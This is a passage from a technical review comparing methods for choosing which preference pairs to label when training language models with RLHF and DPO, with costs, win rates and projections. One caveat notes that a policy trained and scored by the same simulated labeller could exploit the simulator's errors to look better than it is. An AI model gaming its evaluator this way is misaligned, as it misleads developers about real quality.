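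Dwaracherla and colleagues trace one prompt to show how the uncertainty estimates help. The simulated labeller preferred one of two completions 57.5% of the time. Under double Thompson sampling, the reward model at times rated the wrong completion higher, but its range of uncertainty still included the right answer, and it eventually rated the right completion higher. The model trained with Boltzmann exploration still rated the wrong one higher after 40,000 labels. This is a single example, and the difference in quality between the completions was small.

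The tenfold saving depends on where along the win-rate curve it is measured. All the win rates levelled off during the experiment, and on a nearly flat curve a small improvement in win rate corresponds to a large number of labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this levelling off to the reward model's limited capacity. Widening the single head brought no substantial improvement, so the frozen network beneath it may have been more limiting than the head.

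The test also favors rules that select the best completions in the pool for labeling. To choose the best of 100 completions, a reward model has to order the few at the top correctly. Two completions drawn at random have only a 0.9% chance of both being among the ten best, so random pairs include very few of the comparisons that the test depends on. Double Thompson sampling concentrates on those comparisons. The advantage of double Thompson sampling might be smaller in a test where the reward model trained a policy.

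The researchers also tuned each rule separately, trying several learning rates, penalty strengths and numbers of training steps and keeping the values that performed best. These trials cost little with simulated labels, but a developer who paid people would have to buy more labels for tuning or accept less suitable settings. The label counts don't include the labels needed for tuning.

### Training the policy as the labels arrive

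In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a larger experiment, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, which updated both the policy and the reward model after each batch of labels. It used a Gemma model with about nine billion parameters. According to The Weekly Salt's review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, it also used about 200,000 training prompts and a simulated labeller built on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

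In each round, the current policy generates 16 completions for each of 64 prompts. A selection rule picks one of the 120 possible pairs for each prompt, and the simulated labeller judges it. The reward model learns from the 64 new labels, and the policy then learns from the reward model's scores before the next round begins.

The selection rule amounts to infomax, since it picks the pair whose predicted preference probability varies most across 100 heads. Each head adds the outputs of two small networks, one fixed at its random starting weights and the other trained on the labels. Like the penalty in the 2024 experiment, the fixed networks keep the heads' predictions different wherever training on the labels has not yet made them agree. The extra heads increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

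In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the least variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most, which the rule favours, has one completion that calls the comment positive and another that calls it neutral. The rule therefore avoids near-duplicates without comparing the texts directly. Part of its benefit could come from choosing dissimilar completions, which AEPO's diversity term does without labels, but the experiment did not compare the two methods.

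The main baseline was *offline* training, in which the developer collects all the labels before training the reward model and then the policy. Offline training needed more than 200,000 labels to reach the win rate that the new method reached with fewer than 20,000. At $0.67 per human label, the labels would cost more than $134,000 for offline training and less than $13,400 for the new method. Generating 16 completions instead of two would add less than 1% to the cost of each label at Qwen-3-32B's price.

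The same simulator supplied the labels and the win rates in this experiment, with no human labels or judgments, so a policy that learned to exploit the simulator's errors would look better than it was. The Weekly Salt considers the measured gain solid within the simulation but warns that the gain may not carry over to real annotators, other prompts or stronger models.

### How much of the gain comes from selection

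The new method differs from offline training in both its schedule and its choice of pairs. Online training can help even with random pairs, because the labelled pairs then contain completions that the current policy might generate. With offline training, the policy moves away from the model that generated the labelled completions, and the reward model has to score text unlike its training data.

Online training also tends to be unstable. In earlier versions, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to each signal that trains the policy. They describe the nudge as necessary for the gains from online training, so it is part of the training schedule rather than the method for choosing pairs.

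Two intermediate baselines help separate the causes of the gain over offline training. *Periodic* training alternates between collecting a large batch of labels and retraining. The online baseline updates both models after every batch of 64 labels and also generates 16 completions per prompt, but people label two chosen at random. The difference between its curve and the new method's curve estimates the effect of selecting pairs by uncertainty, and the rest of the gain comes from training online.

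Both intermediate baselines did much better than offline training, but neither matched the new method. Online training and selection therefore each contributed, and selection alone must improve label efficiency by less than the whole method does. The paper reports a ratio only for the two together. Their effects multiply, so if online training with random pairs had needed 40,000 labels to match 20,000 selected ones, selection would account for a factor of two and online training for a factor of five. If it had needed 100,000, selection would account for a factor of five and online training for a factor of two. A developer who already trains online should expect only the gain from selection.

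Even the difference between those two curves could partly reflect a change to the reward model as well as the selection of pairs. The baselines' reward model has a linear head, which computes the score as a weighted sum of the network's outputs. The new method uses a head with two hidden layers of 1,024 units and trains the policy on that head's scores. If the larger head predicts preferences better, it would raise the win rate even with random pairs. The 2024 experiment found little benefit from wider heads, which makes a large effect less likely, but it kept the network below the heads frozen. A run with the new heads and random pairs would separate the two changes.

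Online training also involves delays that the label counts leave out. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and the pairs for each round are not ready until people have labelled the previous batch and both models have been updated. A simulated labeller answers at once, so it adds no such wait. A company with labellers on duty could run this schedule, but Han and colleagues' argument for preparing all the pairs in one batch applies fully here.

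### The projected thousandfold gain

The paper predicts that its method, with one million labels, would match offline training on one billion. To get this figure, the researchers fitted a curve to each method's win rates:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $w(n)$ is the win rate after $n$ labels, and the constants $a$ and $b$ differ between methods. The win rate is one half when $n = a$. A larger $b$ means the remaining losses shrink faster as labels accumulate.

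With two such curves, the number of offline labels needed to match $n$ labels under the new method is proportional to $n$ raised to the ratio of the two values of $b$. A tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold gain at one million imply a ratio of about 2.2, which also gives the rows in between.

| Labels with the new method | Offline labels for the same win rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 10 |
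| 58,000 | 2 million | 35 |
| 200,000 | 30 million | 150 |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 |

The prediction for offline training extrapolates from 200,000 labels to 5,000 times as many, so small errors in the fitted exponents can produce large errors in the predicted gain. If the ratio of the exponents were 2 instead of 2.2, the gain at one million labels would be 500-fold. It would be about 70-fold at a ratio of 1.5 and would stay at tenfold at a ratio of 1.

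The fitted curves also assume that the win rate can approach 100% without levelling off first. But if the best possible completion is only a few points better than the baseline's on the Bradley–Terry scale, a noisy labeller will sometimes prefer the baseline, however many labels the developer buys. Neither method can then reach the win rates that the curves show above that ceiling. The win rates in the 2024 experiment levelled off within about 40,000 labels, although the frozen network there may have caused this.

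A much smaller experiment could disprove the projection. According to the table, offline training on two million labels should only match the new method trained on about 58,000. If it instead matched the new method trained on 200,000, the gain would still be tenfold and would have stopped growing. Training the new method on one million labels would also show whether its win rate keeps following the fitted curve. A simulated labeller could provide the labels for both tests, though the training would take a lot of computation.

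Even if the projection is right, developers wouldn't save that much money, because nobody would pay $670 million for one billion human labels, at $0.67 each, to do offline training. In practice, developers need to know how much the win rate improves between 20,000 and one million labels, and they can't work that out from the thousandfold figure.

### Why the variance rule did better in 2026

Infomax did worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024, but the 2026 experiment used a variance rule based on the same principle. The two results are compatible because the 2026 experiment compared its rule only with random pairs. Double Thompson sampling might have done better there too. The settings also differed in ways that probably helped the variance rule.

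| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that generates completions | Gemini Nano, unchanged | Gemma, updated every round |
| Completions per prompt | 100 | 16 |
| Possible pairs per prompt | 4,950 | 120 |
| Heads | 10 | 100 |
| Network beneath the heads | Frozen | Updated with the labels |
| Use of the reward model | Picks the best of 100 completions | Trains the policy |

Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax did worse because it selects pairs for the information their labels would give, whether or not that information helps to find good completions. It may keep refining the score of a completion that earlier labels have shown to be poor, as with R and S in the example. In their experiment, Gemini Nano never changed, so every pool contained the same share of poor completions that infomax could select. In the 2026 experiment, the policy generated fewer poor completions as it improved,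 so the variance rule had fewer of them to choose from.

The number of heads matters because infomax picks the pair with the largest estimated variance, and that estimate is often largest partly by chance. If the heads' predictions are roughly normally distributed, a variance estimated from ten heads has a typical error of 47%, compared with 14% for 100 heads. With ten heads and 4,950 pairs to choose from, infomax would therefore often select a pair whose variance is overestimated. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that using more than ten heads brought little further improvement, but they tested this with double Thompson sampling, which does not compute variances.

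The reward model's task also differed. In the 2024 experiment it was used to pick the single best completion, so its accuracy on the rest of the pool did not matter. In the 2026 experiment the policy learned from comparisons between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring completions in a pool. The reward model therefore also had to identify bad completions, which made labels on uncertain pairs lower in the ranking less likely to be wasted. None of these explanations has been tested directly, because all the settings changed together between the two experiments.

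Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* that neither double Thompson sampling nor purely seeking uncertainty is the best choice when people are paid to label. Double Thompson sampling comes from the theory of dueling bandits and aims for low cumulative regret, so it gives up some information to avoid showing people bad completions. A developer with paid labellers doesn't need to spare them bad completions.

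Their own method uses a form of Thompson sampling and updates the policy online. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, again with a simulated labeller. It needed fewer labels than two other active methods and online training with random pairs. This result, from a different family of models and a different selection rule, supports the finding that selecting pairs improves online training.

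In all three experiments, the completions for a prompt came from a single model. Melikidze and colleagues used the same kind of ensemble with their pool of completions from 30 models, and both infomax and double Thompson sampling did poorly.

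## Experiments on near ties and wide quality gaps

Infomax and double Thompson sampling both tend to pick two completions of similar predicted quality. Theory partly supports this, because a label on a pair with an obvious winner carries little Fisher information. But when the labels are used to train a policy with DPO, researchers disagree about whether the two completions should be close or far apart in predicted quality.

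### Small predicted gaps in iterative DPO

Evidence from 2024 favoured labelling close pairs. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with completions rated by a language model. The resulting policy generated eight completions for each of 20,000 new prompts, giving 28 possible pairs per prompt. The reward model PairRM labelled the selected pairs.

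They predicted the quality gap from the difference between the two completions' implicit DPO scores, or *implicit gap*. This gap is small when DPO training has hardly changed the relative likelihood of the two completions. They tried labelling the pair with the smallest implicit gap, the pair with the largest, and, as a random pair, the first two completions generated. They tested the trained policies on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. Across the training-set sizes they tried, labelling the smallest-gap pairs gave a higher win rate than labelling random pairs, and labelling the largest-gap pairs gave a lower one.

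A second experiment used one random pair per prompt, with all 20,000 pairs ranked by implicit gap. Training on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest gaps gave a better policy than training on all 20,000, so including the labels on the 5,000 widest-gap pairs made the policy worse. Dropping those pairs also dropped their prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing which pair to label for a given prompt.

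The advantage grew over several rounds. In each of three rounds, Yang and colleagues found the smallest-gap pair for each of 10,000 prompts and labelled the half of those pairs with the smallest gaps. The win rate rose in every round. When they labelled the same number of random pairs instead, it rose for one or two rounds and then fell. A policy trained on labels for all 30,000 prompts in a single round also did worse, despite using twice as many labels.

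They also varied how they divided the 30,000 prompts between rounds.

| Prompts in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Win rate, judged by PairRM | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.41% | 13.49% |

They advise spending more of the budget early, because a better early policy generates better completions to label later. But early spending beat equal spending by only 0.4 points according to GPT-4 and lost by 0.2 according to PairRM. The table is stronger evidence against saving most of the budget for the end than for spending most of it early.

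### Two rules that look for wide gaps

Melikidze and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in ActiveUltraFeedback, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Their 30 models range from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so a typical pool contains both excellent and very poor completions. An ensemble of 20 heads gives each completion a mean score and an interval that extends one or two standard deviations of the heads' scores on either side of the mean. The network beneath the heads comes from a strong existing reward model, so it could already identify good completions before the first new label.

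They propose two rules. *Double reverse Thompson sampling* (DRTS) draws a random score for each completion from its interval and takes the completion with the highest score. It then draws new scores and takes the completion with the lowest, redrawing if that is the same completion. *DeltaUCB* is deterministic and picks the pair with the largest optimistic gap, which is the upper bound of one completion minus the lower bound of the other.

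Suppose a pool has four completions with these scores.

| Completion | Mean score | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| C | −1.0 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| D | −0.6 | −1.9 | 0.7 |

DRTS might first draw scores of 1.9, 1.2, −0.9 and 0.1 for A, B, C and D, which makes A the best completion. If it then draws 2.1, 2.4, −1.2 and −0.5, C is the worst, so the labeller compares A with C. Over many draws, DRTS picks A and C 46% of the time, A and D 25%, B and C 19%, and B and D 10%. DeltaUCB always picks B and D, because B could score as high as 2.7 and D as low as −1.9, a gap of 4.6.

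On the same pool, infomax picks C and D, whose order is the least certain, and double Thompson sampling picks A and B. The mean scores of C and D differ by only 0.4 and those of A and B by 0.5, compared with at least 2.1 in any pair that DRTS or DeltaUCB picks. These two new rules still use uncertainty, since they sometimes pick B instead of A, or D instead of C, because B and D have wide intervals.

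### What the wide-gap rules gained

Melikidze and colleagues selected one pair for each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Their judge was the language model Qwen3-235B, which assigns a probability to every rating from 1 to 5. A completion's score is the average rating under those probabilities, which almost eliminates ties. On AlpacaEval, the judge's choices matched human choices 62.7% of the time.

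They used each set of labelled pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The DPO figures below are gains in the average score on four benchmarks, which test school mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2). RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model scores the better completion higher. All scores run from 0 to 1. Before this training, the Llama model averaged 0.506 on the four benchmarks, and the reward model scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2.

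| Selection rule | Completions judged per prompt | Average judged gap | Gain with DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 2 | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | 2 | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
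| DeltaQwen | 0 | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

MaxMin has the judge score the whole pool, then pairs the highest-scoring completion with the lowest-scoring one. DRTS and DeltaUCB gained about as much as MaxMin, with the judge scoring only two completions per prompt. DeltaQwen always pairs completions from the same two models and doesn't use a judge.

Double Thompson sampling selected high-quality completions, as designed. The preferred completions in its pairs averaged 4.86 out of 5, higher than under DRTS, but the rejected ones averaged 4.58, so the policy learned to avoid good answers nearly as often as it learned to imitate them. Infomax mostly selected small, older models, whose erratic quality made their scores uncertain.

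AlpacaEval 2 accounts for much of the average gain. Without it, the average gain is 0.083 for DRTS, 0.077 for DeltaQwen and 0.036 for random pairs, so DRTS still gains more than twice as much as random pairs. On three other collections of prompts, DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random pairs by 0.05 to 0.07 on the full average.

The reward-model results are much less certain. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, DRTS averaged +0.277 and DeltaUCB +0.282 on RewardBench 2, almost the same as the +0.278 they report for random pairs. The DPO gains fell only to +0.114 and +0.101. Melikidze and colleagues had also tuned each rule's settings on the benchmarks, separately for DPO and for reward models, which may have inflated the results in the table. A developer paying people for labels would have to choose one group of settings before buying them.

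### Why 10,000 pairs could beat 60,000

DPO gave a better policy with only 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 pairs chosen by random selection, infomax or double Thompson sampling. That makes DRTS and DeltaUCB at least six times as label-efficient. The ratio is so high partly because random pairs never did well with DPO, however many there were, so a developer can't expect to match DRTS by labeling six times as many random pairs.

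DPO may need few wide-gap pairs because many of them demonstrate the same broad habits, such as answering fully and avoiding obvious mistakes. Reward models improved more gradually. They needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs, about a third fewer than the full dataset, to match the result of training on all of it without active selection. A reward model has to rank completions on many separate qualities, such as factual accuracy, safety and exact compliance with instructions, and it may learn little about one from examples of another. Melikidze and colleagues likewise suggest that diversity matters more than a wide gap for reward models, since random pairs worked well for training them.

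The saving also depends on the training algorithm. IPO and SimPO are alternatives to DPO that also train the policy directly on labelled pairs.

| Algorithm | Gain from random pairs | Gain from DRTS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.046 | +0.127 | 0.081 |
| IPO | +0.123 | +0.158 | 0.035 |
| SimPO | +0.166 | +0.181 | 0.015 |

In separate tests, the average score had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.011 for IPO and 0.015 for SimPO, so the SimPO difference could be due to chance. Switching from DPO to SimPO with random pairs raised the score more than switching from random pairs to DRTS under DPO, and it required no extra labels or completions. But random pairs reached these scores only with large datasets, so DRTS still saved labels under both algorithms.

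### The cost of 30 completions per prompt

Melikidze and colleagues had the judge score all 30 completions in advance so they could test many rules without rerunning it. Generating the completions took about 600 GPU-hours, judging them took another 600, and the selection loop took 32. In ordinary use, the judge would score only the selected pairs, which would take about 40 GPU-hours.

If a language model gives the labels, selecting and judging 60,000 DRTS pairs would take about 672 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for generating and judging 60,000 random pairs. Using 8.4 times as much computing per pair would cancel most or all of a six- to twelvefold saving.

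At $0.67 each, 60,000 human labels cost about $40,000. If a GPU-hour costs $3, the additional computing for DRTS costs about $1,800, or 4% of the labelling bill.

A smaller pool of models might also be enough. With the five largest and five smallest models, DRTS gained 0.090 under DPO, compared with 0.112 with all 30 in the same test.

### Learning from the difference between two weak completions

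DRTS and DeltaUCB build on a hypothesis that Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested on several language models in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that a pair can improve a policy even when the policy can already write something better than both completions, as long as one completion is better than the other.

The simplest test used bold section headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. After supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs where the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Training on pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect on the number it wrote. The model learned from the direction of the difference within each pair, but it added far more headings than the preferred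 answers had, which shows how easily DPO can overshoot.

Geng and colleagues then removed the labeller. They took the prompts from Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe, and always treated Qwen-2.5-3B's answer as better than the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B's. DPO on these pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 pairs, whose labels from GPT-4o cost about $10,000, raised it to 63.0.

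Geng and colleagues explain this with a proof for a simple classifier. Suppose the preferred model's parameters have an overlap of 0.3 with the ideal parameters, and the rejected model's have an overlap of 0.1. Both models make many errors, but the difference between their parameters has an overlap of 0.2 with the ideal, so it points partly in the right direction. Training the policy in that direction helps unless the two models' errors reinforce the policy's own, which is unlikely when there are many parameters.

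The size of the difference also matters. Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the models' answers from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores improved as the average gap between the two models rose to about 0.55, then levelled off. Random pairs from the pool of 30 models had an average gap of 0.96 but still did poorly with DPO. The two studies used different judges, so their gaps may not be directly comparable. A wide average gap may also help less when the way the better completion differs from the worse one varies from pair to pair.

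DeltaQwen, the version that Melikidze and colleagues tested, marks Qwen3-32B's completion as better than Qwen3-0.6B's for every prompt. It had the largest DPO gain of all the rules but did worse than random pairs under IPO and SimPO. Its reward model gained only 0.100, about a third as much as with random pairs. A reward model trained on two models' completions could learn to recognise the larger model's style instead of judging quality.

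### What a human label adds when the winner is predictable

If a developer can predict the winner of a pair, a label changes the training data only when it differs from the prediction. For pairs with a true gap of 3 on the Bradley–Terry scale, people choose the better completion 95% of the time. At $0.67 each, 10,000 labels on such pairs would cost $6,700 and reverse about 500 predictions, or $13.40 per reversal, and some of those reversals would be noise.

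Geng and colleagues measured how much such corrections help when a language model makes them. GPT-4o agreed with the rule of preferring the larger model's completion on 80.5% of pairs, so replacing the rule with its labels reversed about one pair in five. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels had an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 it reached with the rule alone. On ordinary prompts, then, DPO could learn from the general difference between the two models despite many mistakes on individual pairs.

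With DRTS, the labels also improve the reward model that selects later pairs. That model's underlying network had already learned from earlier preference data, so a developer could try using its predictions as labels, much as Pace and colleagues did in West-of-N. Melikidze and colleagues don't report testing this for DRTS, but they tried labelling with a related reward model. Although it scores higher than their judge on RewardBench 2, the fine-tuned models became significantly worse. An independent label can therefore be valuable even when a reward model does well on benchmarks.

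Human labels are also more useful when general quality poorly predicts what people want. For example, a larger model may write better essays than a smaller one but still give advice that a specialist would reject. The predicted winner could then be wrong far more than 5% of the time.

### Predicted gaps, true gaps and the pool

The results conflict partly because the two groups measured different gaps. Yang and colleagues found that PairRM preferred the completion with the higher implicit score in 55% of the smallest-gap pairs and only 63% of the largest-gap pairs. A large implicit gap was therefore weak evidence that one completion was better. The pairs that DRTS selected did differ widely in quality according to the judge, which gave the two completions average scores of 4.75 and 1.97.

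A pair can also have a wide true gap and a small implicit gap, if the policy hasn't yet learned a difference that matters. Huang, Wu and colleagues (*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, 2025) look for such pairs by subtracting the size of the policy's implicit gap from the size of the gap between a reward model's scores. They call the result *alignment potential*.

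| Pair | Reward-model gap | Implicit gap | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference that the policy hasn't learned | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Clear difference that the policy has learned | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Near tie | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In this example, choosing the smallest implicit gap would select the near tie, while choosing the largest reward-model gap would not distinguish between the first two pairs. Huang and colleagues compared these criteria by using each to select about 24,000 pairs, 40% of an existing dataset. Small implicit gaps and large reward-model gaps both gave better results than random selection, and alignment potential gave the best results. On AlpacaEval 2, alignment potential beat random selection by 2.5 points for a Llama model and 6.2 for a Gemma model.

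The same reward model supplied both the gaps and the labels, so its predicted winner was always the labelled winner. In one example, it scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy ranked the correct one higher by 5.5. The pair's alignment potential is only 0.7, below the dataset's average of 1.3, so selecting pairs by alignment potential sensibly keeps this wrong label out of the training data. If a person were labelling the pair, such a strong disagreement between the reward model and the policy could be a good reason to pay for the label.

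Differences between the completion pools explain another part of the conflict. Yang and colleagues chose from eight completions by one policy, which are likely to be more alike than completions from 30 models. When Melikidze and colleagues limited the pool to the 15 largest models, the gain from DRTS under DPO fell to 0.017, less than random pairs gained with the full pool. Geng and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a policy to prefer completions from a 72-billion-parameter model to those from a 32-billion or 14-billion one. The policy got worse and became less likely to generate either kind of completion. Both kinds were much better than the policy's own completions, so lowering their probability probably removed good behaviour.

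Searching for wide gaps therefore makes most sense if the pool contains some clearly bad completions. A developer whose completions all come from one strong policy may not find useful wide-gap pairs. However, the pool's makeup can't explain the whole conflict, because it doesn't explain why pairs with the smallest implicit gap beat random pairs.

### Difficult pairs in datasets with labels

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) selected the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps from labelled datasets, measuring the gaps with a model already trained with DPO. Across four datasets, one of them with human preferences, training on these pairs beat training on a random 10% by 0.9 to 1.3 points in AlpacaEval 2 win rate after correcting for answer length. It also raised reward-model accuracy by 1.3 to 4.0 points, so a policy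 and a reward model don't always need opposite kinds of pair.

Qi and colleagues subtract the rejected completion's score from the preferred one's without taking the absolute value. The smallest gaps are therefore the most negative ones, which come from pairs where the model strongly prefers the completion that the labeller rejected, not from near ties. A developer can find these pairs only after paying for the labels, so the method saves training time but doesn't reduce the cost of labelling.

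*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports the opposite result for DPO. It finds that difficult pairs, defined as those with a high validation loss, hinder training, though larger models can benefit from a higher share of them. If this is the DPO loss, difficult pairs have a low or negative implicit gap, and these are the pairs Qi and colleagues select. They tested Selective DPO, the method from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, as a baseline on the same 10% budget. Its length-corrected win rate was no better than that of random pairs on any of the four datasets. However, keeping only a tenth of the pairs is a severe test for a method meant to remove those that are too difficult.

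*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) measures a pair's difficulty by the gap between its completions' scores, with smaller gaps counted as harder. In its experiments, DPO learned more slowly on 5,000 small-gap pairs than on 5,000 wide-gap pairs and reached lower AlpacaEval 2 win rates. The paper still argues against discarding the small-gap pairs and places them after the wide-gap pairs in training. If training order matters, an experiment that trains on only one kind of pair can underestimate the value of the other.

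| Source | How it measures the gap or difficulty | Pairs that worked better with DPO | Usable before labelling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Policy's implicit gap | Small gap | Yes |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Reward model's score intervals | Wide gap | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Reward-model gap minus implicit gap | Wide reward-model gap, small implicit gap | Yes, with a reward model |
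| Qi and colleagues | Implicit gap in favour of the labelled winner | Small or negative gap | No |
| *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* | Validation loss | Low loss | No |
| *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* | Gap between the completions' scores | Wide gap | Yes, with a scoring model |

In all three comparisons that use scores from a reward model or judge, wide gaps help DPO. Results conflict among the comparisons that assess pairs using the trained model itself, most directly between the two whose measures require the label first. A low implicit gap can mean that the policy has something to learn or that the label is wrong, and the pair's value depends on which is true.

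### Near ties with human labels

Label noise can't explain why Yang and Melikidze reached different conclusions, because neither labeller made random errors. PairRM and the Qwen3 judge both pick the completion they score higher, even if the scores are almost equal, so a pair with a small gap still gets a consistent label that the policy can learn from.

People would be less consistent on near ties than on pairs with a wide quality gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller who compares two completions with a true gap of 0.2 picks the worse one 45% of the time. Of 10,000 such labels, about 4,500 would train the policy to prefer the worse completion, compared with about 470 if the true gap were 3. A majority vote of three labellers would triple the cost and raise the share of correct labels only from 55% to 57%.

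A small implicit gap doesn't always mean a near tie, so a rule like that of Yang and colleagues would also select some pairs that people can judge easily. But if human labellers take longer on small-gap pairs and agree less often, the rule's advantage over choosing pairs at random could shrink or disappear.

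## Does uncertainty-based selection beat random pairs?

Yang and colleagues found that DPO did worse with the largest implicit gaps than with random pairs. Active Preference Learning (APL) selects pairs with large implicit gaps, yet it beat random pairs in the paper that introduced it, *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024). *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested APL on newer models and found no consistent advantage. Models, not people, gave all the labels in both APL studies.

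### How APL chooses what to label

In each round, the current policy generates two completions for each of several thousand prompts. APL scores each prompt and its pair, and the developer buys labels for the 128 highest-scoring pairs, then retrains the policy with DPO on all the labels bought so far. Each prompt has only one pair, so APL chooses which prompts to label, not which of many pairs to label for a given prompt.

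The first of APL's two scores is the *entropy* of the policy's answers to a prompt, estimated from $K$ sampled completions:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)$$

Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. With four possible answers, the entropy is 1.39 if each has a probability of 25%, and 0.17 if one has 97% and the others have 1% each. Prompts with long answers also tend to have high entropy, because a completion's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities.

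The second score is the *implicit reward margin*, the size of the gap between the two completions' implicit DPO scores $s_\theta$:

$$m = \big|\,s_\theta(x, y_1) - s_\theta(x, y_2)\,\big|$$

Muldrew and colleagues tested each score alone and a combined version that filters by entropy first. For summaries of Reddit posts, the combined version sampled 8,192 prompts, kept the 2,048 with the highest entropy and labelled the 128 pairs with the largest margins.

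Oh et al. call APL uncertainty-based, but neither its entropy score nor its margin score measures epistemic uncertainty. A request for a poem has high entropy because many different poems would satisfy it, and more labels wouldn't change that. A large margin means that the policy already ranks one completion well above the other.

### Why a confident ranking might be worth checking

The argument for large margins is that DPO changes the policy most when a label corrects a confident mistake. Each labelled pair changes the policy in proportion to a weight, $\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,l) - s_\theta(x,w)\big)$, where $w$ is the winner and $l$ the loser. With a margin of 0, the weight is 0.50 whichever completion wins. With a margin of 2, it is 0.88 if the label disagrees with the policy's ranking and 0.12 if it agrees, so the correction changes the policy about seven times as much.

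Muldrew and colleagues expect selecting large-margin pairs to help most early in training, when the policy is often wrong. But a large margin raises the average weight only if the policy misranks more than half of the selected pairs. If it ranks 70% of pairs correctly at a margin of 2, the average weight is 0.35, below the 0.50 that a tied pair gets. Any gain must then come from something else, such as greater differences between the two completions.

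The argument is weaker for human labels because labellers make mistakes. If a labeller picks the worse completion in a pair that the policy ranks correctly and confidently, DPO gives that error the same high weight as a useful correction.

### The first results

Muldrew and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone, and a Pythia model with 805 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts.

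GPT-4 labeled the pairs and also judged the trained policies. The team chose it over the cheaper GPT-3.5 because it repeated its own choice more than 90% of the time in a check on 50 pairs, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5. To judge a policy, GPT-4 compared its answers with the starting model's for film reviews, and with summaries written by people for the summary task. The win rates below are averages over nine training runs, with standard errors of 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points.

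| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy only | Margin only | Entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Reddit summaries | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

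The margin rule beat random selection by one to six points. On film reviews, it reached 82% with 256 labels and 87% with 512. By interpolation, random selection needed about 450 and 700 labels to reach the same levels, which gives a label efficiency of 1.4 to 1.8. At 128 labels, the rules hardly differed, as expected, because the policy is identical to the reference before any training and every implicit score is zero.

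As intended, the selected pairs also included many that the policy had ranked confidently but wrongly. Adding the entropy filter helped a little on film reviews but not consistently on summaries, and it required sampling eight completions for every candidate prompt. For summaries, that came to about 544 completions per label, compared with 32 for the margin rule. Muldrew and colleagues therefore recommend the margin rule alone.

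### The 2026 test

Oh and colleagues tested the combined version, with entropy first and margin second. They trained four policies (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B) online, so the completions always came from a recent version of the policy. The prompts came from two datasets, one covering helpfulness and harmlessness and the other, UltraFeedback, covering general instructions.

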